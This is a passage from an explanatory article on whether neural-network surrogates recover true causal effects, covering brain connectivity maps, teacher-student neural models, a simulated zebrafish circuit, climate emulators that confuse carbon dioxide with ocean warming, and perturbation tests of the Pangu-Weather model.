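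| Type of network | Forecast error | Correlation with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 5.303 | −0.11 |
| GRU | 5.375 | 0.62 |
| Transformer | 5.380 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional | 5.392 | 0.88 |
| LSTM | 5.402 | 0.54 |

The network that forecast best, a plain recurrent network, was the least accurate at recovering the connections. The other three sizes of plain recurrent network also forecast better than every network of any other type, and none of them had a correlation above 0.26. Forecast error differs by less than 2% between the first row and the last, so apparently a network can get the connections badly wrong with little loss of forecast accuracy.

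Three regions have only six possible connections between them, so chance could have a large effect on these correlations. But a simulation with 90 regions gave a similar ranking, with correlations of 0.33 for the convolutional network, 0.32 for the transformer, 0.21 for the LSTM and about zero for the other two. Yang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.71 for the convolutional network at one moment, 160 milliseconds after the nudge, compared with 0.31 for Granger causality. An analyst with real data could not have known that this was a good moment to choose.

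The three-region simulation also had no missing common cause, because the region that drives the other two is one of the network's inputs. Yang and colleagues found that Granger causality produced weak false connections between the two driven regions and that the convolutional network mostly suppressed them.

### Comparison with real stimulation

The best available check for human brains comes from recordings in people with implanted electrodes. Luo and colleagues used the F-TRACT atlas, which combines such recordings from 613 patients with epilepsy. Doctors sent brief electrical pulses into one site and recorded the voltage responses at others. The combined data give a matrix of how strongly stimulating each cortical region affects the others.

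Across the whole brain, NPI's map correlated at 0.33 with this matrix, compared with 0.20 for functional connectivity. NPI's map also matched the matrix better for the outgoing and incoming connections of individual regions. It therefore contains information about real stimulation that plain correlations lack.

A correlation of 0.33 means that the map accounts for only about 11% of the variation in real responses, compared with 4% for functional connectivity. Even a perfect map might not score very high, because the scans came from healthy volunteers and the stimulation data from patients with epilepsy, and because an electrical response within a fraction of a second is a different measurement from a change in blood oxygen. Neighbouring regions tend to have strong connections by any measure, so distance alone could produce part of the agreement.

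The comparison with real stimulation is the only check that could expose an edge caused by an unmeasured region. If a hidden input drives two cortical regions that do not influence each other, a pulse in one will not reach the other. An overall correlation does not show how often this happens. It would be more useful to report the share of NPI's strongest connections for which real stimulation produced no response.

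Luo and colleagues' other comparisons are less relevant to this problem. Their map had a correlation of 0.42 with wiring strength in diffusion imaging, on a logarithmic scale, but diffusion imaging does not show which way signals travel. When they repeated the analysis on 2,600 participants from a study of adolescents, the average map had a correlation of 0.86 with the original. Repeated training runs on the same person also gave similar maps. Reproducibility rules out many accidents of training, but a spurious edge caused by an unmeasured region would be just as reproducible, since everyone in both studies has that region.

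### The thalamus as a shared input

The thalamus, deep in the brain, is the most obvious candidate for a missing common cause. It exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex, and a single thalamic site can influence several cortical regions. If a network receives only cortical signals, NPI may therefore report connections between cortical regions that real stimulation would not confirm.

The shared signal could produce spurious edges even if it reached the two regions at the same time. Blood-oxygen signals change slowly, and rain that was correlated from one hour to the next produced spurious edges in both directions between the rivers even when it reached both in the same hour. Luo and colleagues found that 86% of the connections that passed their strength threshold ran both ways. They reasonably attribute this to the brain's largely reciprocal wiring, but persistent common inputs would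 produce the same pattern. An earlier draft under the same title, Liu (2024), used a network that received only the latest reading and reported 73%, so the percentage also depends on the predictor or other details of the analysis.

Luo and colleagues included 19 subcortical regions in training to reduce bias from unobserved areas, although they analysed only the connections within the cortex. They do not name the 19 regions, but the standard Human Connectome Project division also has 19 subcortical structures, including the left and right thalamus. The networks' input therefore probably included the thalamus, as one average signal for each side.

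The thalamus consists of separate nuclei that project to different areas of cortex, so two averages are a poor record of its activity. In an extreme case, 12 nuclei would fluctuate independently and equally strongly, and one of them would drive two cortical regions as the rain drives the two rivers. The average of all 12 would then be as poor a record of that nucleus as a rain gauge with a noise variance of 11 is of the rain, and including the average would reduce the spurious weight only from 0.80 to 0.79. Real nuclei do not fluctuate independently, so the average should help more than this, but it is unlikely to remove the problem.

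*Toward Optimizing Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Cortical Modulation* (2026) extends NPI by measuring the thalamus in far more detail. Its surrogate has the same number of cortical regions, 360, and 442 thalamic voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, covering 12 nuclei. The thalamic voxels are therefore both measured common causes and places to stimulate. The study uses the resulting map to search for a few thalamic sites whose stimulation would produce a desired pattern of cortical activity.

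Noise levels differ across the brain, so the extension gives errors on cleaner signals more weight during training. This should improve the fit, but the inputs remain noisy, and adjusting for a noisy measurement of a common cause removes only part of a spurious edge. Neighbouring voxels also have similar signals, so there may be too little independent variation to tell which of them drives a given region. Another training term keeps the results consistent between coarse and fine divisions of the thalamus, which constrains the network but cannot supply the missing variation. The network also omits other possible common inputs, such as the brainstem centres that control alertness.

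The researchers compared the new maps with resting scans from 12 people and with data from two macaques in which infrared light had stimulated one thalamic nucleus, the medial pulvinar. They report that the predictions agree with known structures. The macaque test is small, but it uses real stimulation at the kind of site that matters here.

Larger tests in humans are becoming possible. Lyu, Stiger and colleagues (2025) mapped causal connections among 4,864 sites in 27 people with electrodes in the cortex and several thalamic nuclei (*Mapping human thalamocortical connectivity with electrical stimulation and recording*). *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation* (2026) found that the electrical relationship between thalamus and cortex is asymmetric. A surrogate that included both regions could be checked against this asymmetry, which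 functional connectivity cannot represent.

### Imitating a network from a few of its neurons

The same problem is more severe for researchers who record single neurons, because they usually observe only a tiny fraction of a circuit. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) studies it with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, represents the brain. The other, the student, learns to reproduce the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, often 5% of them. The conditions favour the student, because its neurons obey the same basic equation as the teacher's and the outside input is either known exactly or pure noise.

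The first two teachers both keep a running total of an input signal, as a brain might when weighing evidence. One is a *line attractor*, in which an input pushes activity along a line of stable states and the activity stays where it was pushed. The other is a *feedforward chain*, in which each stage of activity excites the next and then fades, so a signal lasts only while it is travelling down the chain. With 5% of the neurons observed, the students reproduced the recorded activity of both teachers very well, but both students were line attractors.

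A common test for a line attractor compares how slowly patterns of activity decay. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the longest and second-longest decay times, and researchers have taken values above 1 as evidence for a line attractor. Both students scored above 6, meaning that one pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, although the real chain had no such long-lasting pattern.

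For linear networks driven by noise, Qian and colleagues derive what the student learns from an endless recording. If B contains the teacher's true weights and S the covariances of its neurons' activity, and o and h stand for observed and hidden neurons, their result for a student without regularisation can be rearranged as

learned weights = Bₒₒ + Bₒₕ Sₕₒ Sₒₒ⁻¹

The first term contains the true weights among the observed neurons. The second multiplies the weights from hidden neurons to observed ones by the best linear estimate of the hidden activity from the observed activity. The two-river weight has the same form. The true influence of the first river on the second is 0, the rain's weight is 1, and the best estimate of the rain is 0.8 times the first gauge's reading, so the weight is 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

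Suppose the recording covers only the last 25 neurons of a very long chain. The formula shows that the student learns every link among those 25 correctly but adds a false one, from the first of the 25 to itself, with a weight close to 1. That neuron receives slowly changing input from the hidden part of the chain, so the hidden neurons are a common cause of its earlier and later activity. The false link represents the resulting persistence as the neuron's own memory.

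Virtual stimulation of this student would give a wrong answer. In the real chain, a pulse to that neuron would travel down the remaining stages and disappear, but in the student the false self-connection would keep it going for a long time. An experimenter who could stimulate the real neuron in the same way would see the difference at once.

The student made similar mistakes with other teachers. Qian and colleagues tried *low-rank* networks, a popular model of the cortex in which the connections among many neurons combine only a few patterns. Students trained on 5% of the neurons learned a line attractor when the teacher had two such patterns and a plane of nearly stable states when it had three, although neither teacher had a slowly decaying pattern of its own. With nonlinear neurons, students also learned false resting states and false *limit cycles*, or self-sustaining rhythms. Four training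 methods all produced false limit cycles, and adding hidden units to the student did not solve the problem.

When the teacher was a line attractor with symmetric connections, the student recovered it, even from 5% of the neurons. The method therefore finds real line attractors but also spurious ones, so a positive result is weak evidence of whether one exists. Neuroscientists have used such fits to argue that line attractors underlie aggression and the accumulation of reward. Qian and colleagues recommend testing those proposals by directly disturbing the neurons, which other researchers have begun to do in the hypothalamus.

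Their results apply less directly to NPI, which uses averages over whole regions and covers nearly all of the cortex instead of a small sample of cells. But they still weaken the case for trusting a surrogate because it reproduces the recorded activity. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which offers simulated datasets for testing models of neural activity, likewise calls accurate reconstruction of activity an unreliable sign that a model is correct.

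Recovering the hidden variables may not be enough either. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, trained networks on the simulated current and voltage of a single nerve cell, whose behaviour depends on three hidden gating variables that control the flow of ions through its membrane. When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the networks' internal states and the voltage together explained over 99% of the variance in the fastest gate, compared with 97.6% for voltage alone. But the decoded gate opened and closed at a speed that disagreed with the true equations, so predictions of its response to a new disturbance could still be wrong.

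### A simulated fish with a known circuit

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tests whether knowing the wiring helps. It uses a detailed simulation of a larval zebrafish, including its body, the surrounding water and the circuit that makes it swim along with a moving scene. Signals from the eyes drive 8 units in a first visual area, which drive 24 units in a second, which drive 4 command units that control swimming. The activity of all 36 units was recorded every millisecond while the simulated fish watched four patterns of motion. Three patterns were used for training and ordinary testing, and the fourth was used to test whether a model could handle a pattern it hadn't been trained on.

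A language model wrote programs for the predictor and repeatedly improved them, producing up to 500 programs per search. Each program had to predict all 36 units up to 256 milliseconds ahead, given the visual input and whether the fish was swimming. One search allowed any structure. The other gave the language model an outline of how the three groups of units depend on one another and a table showing which units in the first visual area connect to which in the second, but not the signs or strengths of those connections.

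On the familiar patterns, the best program from the free search was nearly perfect, with an average error almost ten times lower than that of established forecasting methods. On the new pattern, its error rose sharply, and the best program from the search with the wiring was much more accurate. At longer horizons, that program's error on the new pattern was more than ten times lower than that of the established methods. The free program's problem could not have been detected from forecasting scores on familiar patterns alone.

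The researchers then read each program's connections from its gradients. The free program largely missed the connections from the first visual area to the second and instead had connections within the second area, which do not exist in the simulated fish. The program with the wiring recovered the signs and relative strengths of the true connections, and its overall connectivity error was more than 30 times lower.

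The inputs included every unit and everything that drove them, so a hidden common cause can't explain this failure. The likely explanation is a lack of independent variation. In the simulation, the second area's activity is an exact function of the first area's, and the first area moves at most 1% of the way towards its new target each millisecond. A unit in the second area therefore has almost the same value as it had a millisecond earlier. A program can forecast that value from the unit's own past nearly as well as from its true causes, and the training data contain no moments when the two point to different values.

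The test of connections also put the free program at a disadvantage. The researchers averaged the gradients over 11 artificial states in which all 36 units had the same value, from 0 to 1, with the visual input switched off. The fish's circuit would hardly ever be in such a state, so some of the free program's responses may have been accidents. However, its poor forecasts for the new pattern are independent evidence that it had learned something wrong.

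The success of the other program is also partly built in. The researchers specified which connections exist and that the second area has none from its own past, so the program had to find only whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. That would still be valuable for a real zebrafish, for which a complete wiring diagram is in progress. No such diagram exists for human brains at that level of detail, and diffusion imaging gives only approximate routes without directions.

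A correct wiring diagram does not compensate for a missing input. Lueckmann and colleagues took the true circuit, with the correct connections and strengths, and set its visual signal to zero. The circuit then forecast worse than a rule that repeats each unit's last value, because its activity died away without input, whereas the moving scene sustained activity in the recordings. Giving the circuit an average visual signal would have been a fairer comparison and would probably have reduced the error. But a search that judged programs by their forecasts, without access to the visual signal, would have ranked the repeating rule above the true circuit. When the visual signal was restored, the true circuit's error fell to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

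## Climate emulators that confused carbon dioxide with ocean warming

The free program for the zebrafish got the connections wrong even though its data included every unit. A family of climate models had the same problem with two of their inputs, sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide (CO₂) concentration. Both have risen for decades, and networks trained on those decades reproduced the climate well without learning how much each input contributes. Some of these networks imitate a physics simulator, so researchers found the error by making the same change to one input in both the network and the simulator and comparing the results.

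### A network that steps the atmosphere forward

A conventional climate model solves equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. A *climate emulator* is a neural network that learns to reproduce such a model, or the observed atmosphere, with much less computation. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes an emulator from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2). The emulator divides the globe into one-degree cells and the atmosphere into eight layers. It predicts temperature, humidity and wind six hours ahead from their current values, and repeats this step in a rollout to simulate decades. It simulates about 1,500 years per day, roughly 100 times as fast as a physics model of similar resolution.

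The network predicts only some of its inputs. At every step, the researchers supply the sea surface temperature, the sea ice, the incoming sunlight and a single global figure for CO₂. They can intervene on any of these just by supplying different numbers.

Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained one version, ACE2-ERA5, on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. They trained another, ACE2-SHiELD, on the output of SHiELD, a physics-based model of the atmosphere from the US agency NOAA. For ACE2-SHiELD, the world graph is SHiELD's own graph, and anyone can find the true effect of a change by rerunning SHiELD with that change.

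Both versions matched the historical record well. In 81-year rollouts starting in 1940, ACE2-ERA5's yearly global temperatures matched the record with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Two SHiELD runs that differ only in their starting weather match each other with an R² of 0.97.

### Why the two inputs rise together

CO₂ traps heat, and the ocean slowly absorbs much of that heat, so rising CO₂ warms the ocean. The warmer ocean heats the air above it, and winds carry the warmth and moisture over land. CO₂ also acts directly on radiation, and its clearest direct effect on temperature is to cool the stratosphere, the layer above the weather.

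Most of the warming near the ground comes through the ocean. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, cite experiments in which physics models reproduced the historical rise in global temperature when given the observed ocean temperatures, even with CO₂ held at its pre-industrial level.

An emulator trained on six-hour steps gets little information about the separate effects of the ocean and CO₂. CO₂ rose from 307 parts per million (ppm) in 1940 to 363 in 1997, or about 0.0007 ppm per step. ACE2's training error measured its predictions for the next two steps, over which the long-term trend is tiny compared with the weather. A network could learn to predict that trend from the ocean, CO₂ or a mixture with hardly any change in its training error.

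### Changing one input at a time

Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran ACE2-SHiELD with CO₂ held at its 1940 level while the ocean warmed as it did in reality. The stratosphere stopped cooling, as it should. But the air near the surface also lost much of its warming trend, mostly over land at high latitudes, where a warmer ocean and less sea ice should have kept temperatures rising. They had no SHiELD run with fixed CO₂ to compare this with.

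Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) produced that run in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, holding CO₂ at its 1979 level. SHiELD kept warming with the ocean, but ACE2-SHiELD, given the same inputs, warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020. Clark and colleagues plot SHiELD's warming without giving a number, but for scale, the real world warmed by roughly 0.8 K over those years.

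In a second test, they made the ocean 4 K warmer everywhere and left CO₂ at its historical values. Physics models respond with warming over the ocean and even more over land. ACE2-SHiELD warmed only slightly over the ocean and cooled over land. An earlier study that they cite found the emulator's rainfall response surprisingly realistic, so a plausible rainfall response did not guarantee a plausible temperature response.

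The third test needs an ocean that can respond. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, attached the emulator to a *slab ocean*, a single layer of water whose temperature follows a simple energy equation. They trained it on SHiELD simulations that used the same kind of ocean and had settled at one, two and four times the 1997 level of CO₂. It then predicted the climate at three times the 1997 level, which was not in its training data, with a typical error of less than 0.6 K in the pattern of surface warming.

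But that climate had also settled, so the ocean temperature still matched the CO₂ level. When the researchers abruptly quadrupled CO₂, the ocean had not yet warmed to match. In SHiELD, the stratosphere cooled by about 7.5 K over 60 days, and the lower atmosphere warmed gradually with the ocean. ACE2-SOM's atmosphere quickly shifted to the climate it had learned for quadrupled CO₂, in less than 15 days in the stratosphere and about 90 in the lower atmosphere.

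The predicted energy flows into the atmosphere were far too small to supply the heat for this jump. The slab ocean warmed at about the right rate, but only because large errors in the energy flows at its surface happened to cancel, so checking only the ocean temperature would have missed the problem.

All of these tests are rollouts, in which errors can build up. The 2024 paper also includes a one-step test, in which Clark and colleagues held the atmosphere and surface fixed, changed only the CO₂ input and recorded the predicted flows of radiation. Only two of the six flows should change noticeably: infrared radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere should fall, and infrared radiation reaching the ground from above should rise. ACE2-SOM got both roughly right, but it also changed two flows of sunlight and the infrared radiation emitted by the ground, which depends on the ground's temperature.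 These three extra responses are spurious edges, and they can't be the result of accumulated errors because the test covers only one step.

### Two measured inputs and one history

All three rollouts can be explained if the emulators relied too much on CO₂ and too little on the ocean. When CO₂ stayed fixed, most of the warming disappeared. When only the ocean warmed, the emulators responded too weakly. When CO₂ quadrupled, the atmosphere warmed ahead of the ocean.

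The emulators confused CO₂ with ocean warming because the two did not vary independently in the data. A warm ocean always came with high CO₂, so many ways of dividing the weight between them gave almost equally good forecasts, as with the rain and the river that nearly copied it. A hidden common cause was not to blame, because CO₂, which influences both the ocean and the atmosphere, was one of the inputs, as was ocean temperature. Causal sufficiency concerns which variables are included and guarantees nothing about how they vary, so Wang and colleagues' theorem needed a separate condition for that.

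Three details support this diagnosis. The first is that ACE2 accurately reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and then fades while CO₂ keeps rising. The network could learn the effects of ocean temperature where the data separated them from those of CO₂.

One of the predicted flows of sunlight barely responded to CO₂ in the main ACE2-SOM network, as it should, but did respond in other networks that differed only in their random starting weights. If the training data had determined how this flow depends on CO₂, the starting weights should have mattered less.

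Clark and colleagues also trained versions of ACE2-SOM on a simulation in which CO₂ rose by 2% a year for 70 years. The training data included many more levels of CO₂, but the ocean still warmed along with it, and these networks failed the sudden quadrupling and the one-step test in the same way.

Too much weight on CO₂ explains why the land didn't warm enough in the 4 K test, but not why it cooled. No year in ACE2-SHiELD's training data had an ocean nearly that warm, so the cooling may have been partly an artifact of extrapolation.

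### Redrawing carbon dioxide every 30 days

Clark and colleagues' 2026 remedy was to produce data in which the two inputs vary separately. They ran nine new SHiELD simulations of five years each. In all nine, the ocean followed its normal seasonal cycle plus a uniform warming of 1 K per year. Every 30 days, a random draw set the CO₂ level:

CO₂ = 2ⁿ × C

Here n is a random number between −2 and 2, with every value equally likely. The central level C is one, two or four times the 1997 level, with three simulations for each. CO₂ could therefore take any value from about 91 to 5,800 ppm, whatever the ocean temperature. They randomised the exponent because the effect of CO₂ on radiation depends roughly on the logarithm of its concentration, and they waited 30 days between draws to give the stratosphere time to adjust.

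Drawing CO₂ levels at random prevents the climate from influencing them, and the fixed ocean schedule prevents CO₂ from influencing the ocean. Observing a CO₂ level in these simulations is therefore equivalent to setting it, so E[Y | CO₂ = x] equals E[Y | do(CO₂ = x)] for any outcome Y. A network can then learn the effect of an intervention by ordinary forecasting.

Clark and colleagues trained eight networks to find out whether the new data made the difference. Four of them received the random-CO₂ simulations. In each group of four, two networks had a rule that forces the atmosphere's energy budget to balance, and networks with the same data and the same rule setting differed only in their random start. All eight trained on 90 simulated years. The networks with the new data had 30 years each of history, settled climates and random CO₂, while the others had 45 years each of history and settled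 climates. The two groups therefore differ in the content of their data but not in the amount, and every network has the same inputs.

The table compares the earlier emulators with the new networks that include the energy rule:

| Test | Earlier emulator | New network without random CO₂ | New network with random CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ fixed at 1979 level | Warms by only about 0.3 K (ACE2-SHiELD) | Reasonable near the surface, stratosphere too cold | Close to SHiELD |
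| Ocean 4 K warmer | Land cools (ACE2-SHiELD) | Better, but still inaccurate | Typical error of 0.22 K |
| New random sequence of CO₂ | Surface temperature follows CO₂ (ACE2-SOM) | Smaller errors, but stratosphere adjusts too abruptly | Close to SHiELD |
| CO₂ suddenly quadrupled | Jumps almost at once (ACE2-SOM) | Slower, but wrong climate even after 10 years | Close to SHiELD |

The 0.22 K figure is the global root-mean-square error in the change in near-surface air temperature, averaged over 2012 to 2020. This error is small compared with the 4 K of ocean warming.

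The network without random CO₂ did surprisingly well in the first test. A likely reason is that its two kinds of data pair CO₂ with different ocean temperatures. In the historical simulations, the ocean has not finished responding to the CO₂ already in the air, whereas in the settled climates it has. Mixing the two lets CO₂ and ocean temperature vary a little independently of each other, apparently enough for a mild test but not for a warming of 4 K.

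Besides varying CO₂ and ocean temperature independently, the new simulations covered a much wider range of CO₂, which Clark and colleagues think partly explains the better stratospheric temperatures. The simulations also included sudden changes, from which a network can learn how fast the atmosphere responds. In the 4 K test, though, CO₂ stayed at historical levels. The comparison network had already been trained on warm oceans in the settled climates, but not on warm oceans with ordinary CO₂ levels, so independent variation is probably the main reason for the improvement in that test.

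The 2024 paper had suggested that emulating the sudden quadrupling of CO₂ might require building more physics into the network. The energy rule was a step in that direction, and it slowed the jump in networks without random CO₂. But networks with random CO₂ got the response right and approximately conserved energy even without the rule. They also reproduced the fall in reflected sunlight that follows a quadrupling, which comes mainly from a loss of cloud, although the emulator does not represent clouds explicitly.

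The new emulator matched the older ones overall on historical and settled climates, though its temperature errors were somewhat larger around sea ice. It was less reliable over very long periods. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the stratosphere suddenly changed in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 K in about eight years. Further tests suggested that neither the random CO₂ nor the energy rule was the main cause.

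Nobody can apply this method to the Earth, because it requires randomising CO₂ every month and making the ocean follow a schedule. Clark and colleagues randomised CO₂ inside SHiELD, so their network learned SHiELD's response, including any errors in it. They also varied only CO₂. Methane and aerosols (fine particles) affect the climate too, and an emulator for realistic emission scenarios would need data that also separate their effects.

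Emulators can also have trouble separating the effects of different parts of the ocean. Ai2's *New applications of ACE2* reports a test in which researchers changed ocean temperatures in an emulator and compared its radiation response with that of the physics model it imitates. The global response was surprisingly good but not accurate enough to replace the physics model, and Ai2 suggests that training on more varied patterns of ocean temperature might greatly improve it. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) applies the same kind of test to the version trained on ERA5. Its responses might be closer to those of the real atmosphere, but Ai2 points out that they can't be checked rigorously, because nobody can repeat the Earth's history with one patch of ocean warmer.

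### Leaving carbon dioxide out

Another way to prevent a network from relying too much on CO₂ is to remove it from the inputs. The organisers of AIMIP, a project that compares AI climate models under common rules, chose this option. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes eight models from six groups. The rules called for training the models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, then simulating 1979 to 2024 from observed ocean temperatures, sea ice and sunlight.

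Their reason was that a network can infer the year from CO₂, because the gas's yearly average rises almost without interruption. A value of 363 ppm identifies 1997, when one of the strongest El Niños on record developed, and a network could memorise the weather that went with that number. This would improve its fit to the training years but would be useless in 2015, when CO₂ reached levels absent from the training data.

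Removing CO₂ solves that problem but makes it a hidden common cause of the ocean's warming and the atmosphere's changes. The weight on ocean temperature then combines two effects:

weight on ocean = effect of the ocean + effect of CO₂ × rise in CO₂ per degree of ocean warming

The stratosphere is the clearest case. In SHiELD it cools by about 3.75 K for each doubling of CO₂. Suppose CO₂ rises by a quarter of a doubling while the ocean warms by 0.5 K, which is roughly what happened in recent decades. The stratosphere cools by about 0.9 K, and a predictor without CO₂ as an input would learn to associate this with the ocean, at about 1.9 K of cooling per degree of ocean warming. If someone then warmed the ocean by 4 K, the predictor would predict 7.5 K of stratospheric cooling. Yet in SHiELD's run with fixed CO₂, the stratosphere's temperature stayed roughly the same while the ocean warmed.

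Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained a version of ACE2-SHiELD without CO₂ as an input, and its stratosphere still cooled over the decades, though somewhat too little. The ocean and sea ice were the only inputs with a long-term trend, so the network must have used them as stand-ins for CO₂. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that AIMIP's models can do the same.

The merged weight does no harm as long as CO₂ and ocean temperature keep rising in the same proportion, but it leads to wrong predictions when only the ocean temperature changes. The error should be small for air near the surface, since most of the warming there comes through the ocean.

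Without CO₂, however, some of the models failed to learn enough from the ocean. ACE2.1-ERA5, the version of ACE2 in AIMIP, underestimated the warming in both the training and test years. An earlier version that received CO₂ had reproduced the trend, so CO₂ probably accounted for much of its good fit. Two other models without CO₂ input, NeuralGCM and DLESyM, came closer to the observed warming after 2014.

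AIMIP also asked for simulations with the ocean 2 K and 4 K warmer. Models trained on observations have no exact answer to be checked against here, so Henn and colleagues compared them with GFDL-CM4, a physics model. DLESyM and a version of NeuralGCM matched its pattern fairly closely: the air over the ocean warmed about as much as the water, and the land warmed more. Two other models warmed but lacked the extra warming over land. ACE2.1-ERA5 and two other models warmed too little over the ocean and cooled over land.

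ACE2.1-ERA5 therefore had the same error as ACE2-SHiELD without ever receiving CO₂ as an input, so confusion between CO₂ and ocean warming cannot be the only cause of the land cooling. Its training data never included an ocean that was 2 K warmer everywhere, and a network's design seems to affect how it handles such a change. Henn and colleagues found that one possible cause, the artificial ocean temperatures that some models use over land, did not explain the differences.

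All eight models had simulated the historical atmosphere reasonably well, but those simulations would not have revealed how differently the models respond to a warmer ocean. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls success on the historical record necessary but insufficient for a credible climate model.

### Hiding inputs at random

In October 2026, Yermakov and colleagues tried to improve the network's warming trend under AIMIP's rules by changing its training. At each training step they hid up to 20 of its 40-odd inputs, chosen at random, by replacing them with their long-term averages. Extra inputs marked the missing values, and the network still had to predict everything, including the hidden variables. This makes a network less likely to depend on any single input. After training, the network receives all its inputs.

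Along with this masking, they subtracted the global average surface temperature from every temperature input before each prediction and supplied that average separately. The network then predicts departures from the average, which are less likely to leave the range of its training data as the world warms.

With the second change in both networks, masking gave these results for the air nearest the surface:

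| | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Error in warming trend, 1979–2008 | −0.06 K per decade | −0.02 K per decade |
| Error in warming trend, 2015–2024 | −0.28 K per decade | −0.18 K per decade |
| Typical error in yearly temperature, 2015–2024 | 0.40 K | 0.27 K |

The masked network still warmed too slowly in the test period, but the shortfall was about a third smaller. Without the second change, masking improved the test-period trend but increased the typical temperature error from 0.30 to 0.51 K. With or without that change, masking also made predictions of the amount of water in the atmosphere less accurate after 2014.

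Each of these figures comes from one trained network. Yermakov and colleagues also trained five networks of each kind on a coarser grid. In those networks, masking changed the average trend error only from −0.23 to −0.20 K per decade, less than the typical difference between networks of the same kind. The error in yearly temperature fell more clearly, from 0.26 to 0.17 K. So the evidence that masking improves temperatures in the test years is fairly good, but the size of the trend error reduction in the table may be partly due to luck.

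Masking also differs from Clark and colleagues' remedy because it leaves the outcome unchanged. When they redrew CO₂, SHiELD calculated how the atmosphere would respond. When Yermakov and colleagues hide the ocean temperature, the training target is still the weather that followed the real ocean temperature, so the network learns to predict that weather from whatever other inputs are correlated with it. This can make a forecast more robust, but it adds no independent variation and may even strengthen the network's reliance on proxies. The temperature results above come from the historical record, in which ocean temperature and CO₂ rose together, so they cannot show whether masking brought the network's response to the ocean closer to the real effect.

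## Weather models tested with local disturbances

Carbon dioxide and ocean temperature, the two inputs that the climate emulators confused, hardly change in a week. A forecast for the next few days depends mainly on the current state of the air, which global weather models receive in great detail. Pangu-Weather, an early transformer for weather forecasting, takes in the temperature, humidity, wind and height at 13 pressure levels, along with sea-level pressure and the temperature and wind near the ground. These inputs total about 70 million numbers on its quarter-degree grid.

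Causal sufficiency is closer to being true when the input covers so much of the atmosphere. A storm that brings rain to two towns, for example, is a measured common cause, because the network receives its winds, pressure and moisture. Pangu-Weather's input still leaves out some influences, including sea surface temperature, soil moisture and the deeper ocean, and its grid is too coarse to show individual clouds.

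Warm water moistens the air above it and strengthens passing storms, so a network without ocean temperatures may rely partly on humidity as a proxy for them. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (2025) argues that networks trained on records that omit such variables can reproduce a system's variability and make good short-term forecasts but still respond wrongly to a disturbance.

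### A speed limit for arrows

Nobody can disturb the real atmosphere to check a network's causal graph, but physics rules out some edges in the world graph. A disturbance cannot affect distant weather before a wave or the wind can carry it there. The fastest wave that matters for weather travels at about 50 metres per second, according to *Learning to Advect* (2026), and so covers about 1,080 km in six hours. Sound covers roughly 7,000 km in that time. In a six-hour forecast, a strong response more than about 1,080 km from the disturbance is suspicious, and any response beyond roughly 7,000 km is a spurious edge.

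Most physics-based models use numerical methods that limit how fast a disturbance can spread, but a trained network has no such built-in limit. In *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend testing this directly by starting from a nearly steady atmosphere, adding a large disturbance at a single grid point and measuring how fast it spreads.

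This test can expose some hidden common causes. El Niño's warm water affects both the air over the tropical Pacific and, within weeks, the weather in North America. A network without ocean temperatures could learn a direct edge from the Pacific air to Canadian weather, and a disturbance would then travel along it far too fast. The test would miss a spurious edge between neighbouring grid cells, because a disturbance could plausibly cross that distance quickly.

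### Four disturbances in Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, expected Pangu-Weather to fail by responding globally and immediately to a local disturbance, because nothing in its training prevented long-range arrows.

They first needed an atmosphere in which nothing else was happening. Averaging many winters gives a smooth state x̄, but the network N does not hold that state steady, so they subtracted its drift at every step:

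next state = N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here f is any added heating. If x equals x̄ and f is zero, the next state is x̄ again. For example, if the network warmed one place in the average atmosphere by 0.3 degrees per day, the correction would remove 0.3 degrees there each day. Any further change in the rollout should then come from the disturbance.

| Disturbance | What theory predicts | What Pangu-Weather did |
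|---|---|---|
| Weak, steady heating of the air over the equator at 120°E | Air flows towards the heating along the equator, circulations form on either side, and waves spread to higher latitudes | All of these appeared, and the waves were stronger in the winter hemisphere |
| A trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific in winter | A surface storm forms east of the trough, and new highs and lows develop further east | A storm had formed by day 2, and the disturbance reached western North America by day 4 |
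| Low pressure at one level, with no matching wind | Air moves towards the low, and the Earth's rotation turns it until it circles the low | The wind was nearly circling the low after six hours |
| A small low over the tropical Atlantic in late summer | It becomes a hurricane only if it starts strong enough and the air is moist | Lows weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, stronger ones grew quickly, and a strong one in dry air decayed |

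The speeds were realistic too. The Pacific disturbance crossed about 7,000 km in four days, or roughly 20 metres per second.

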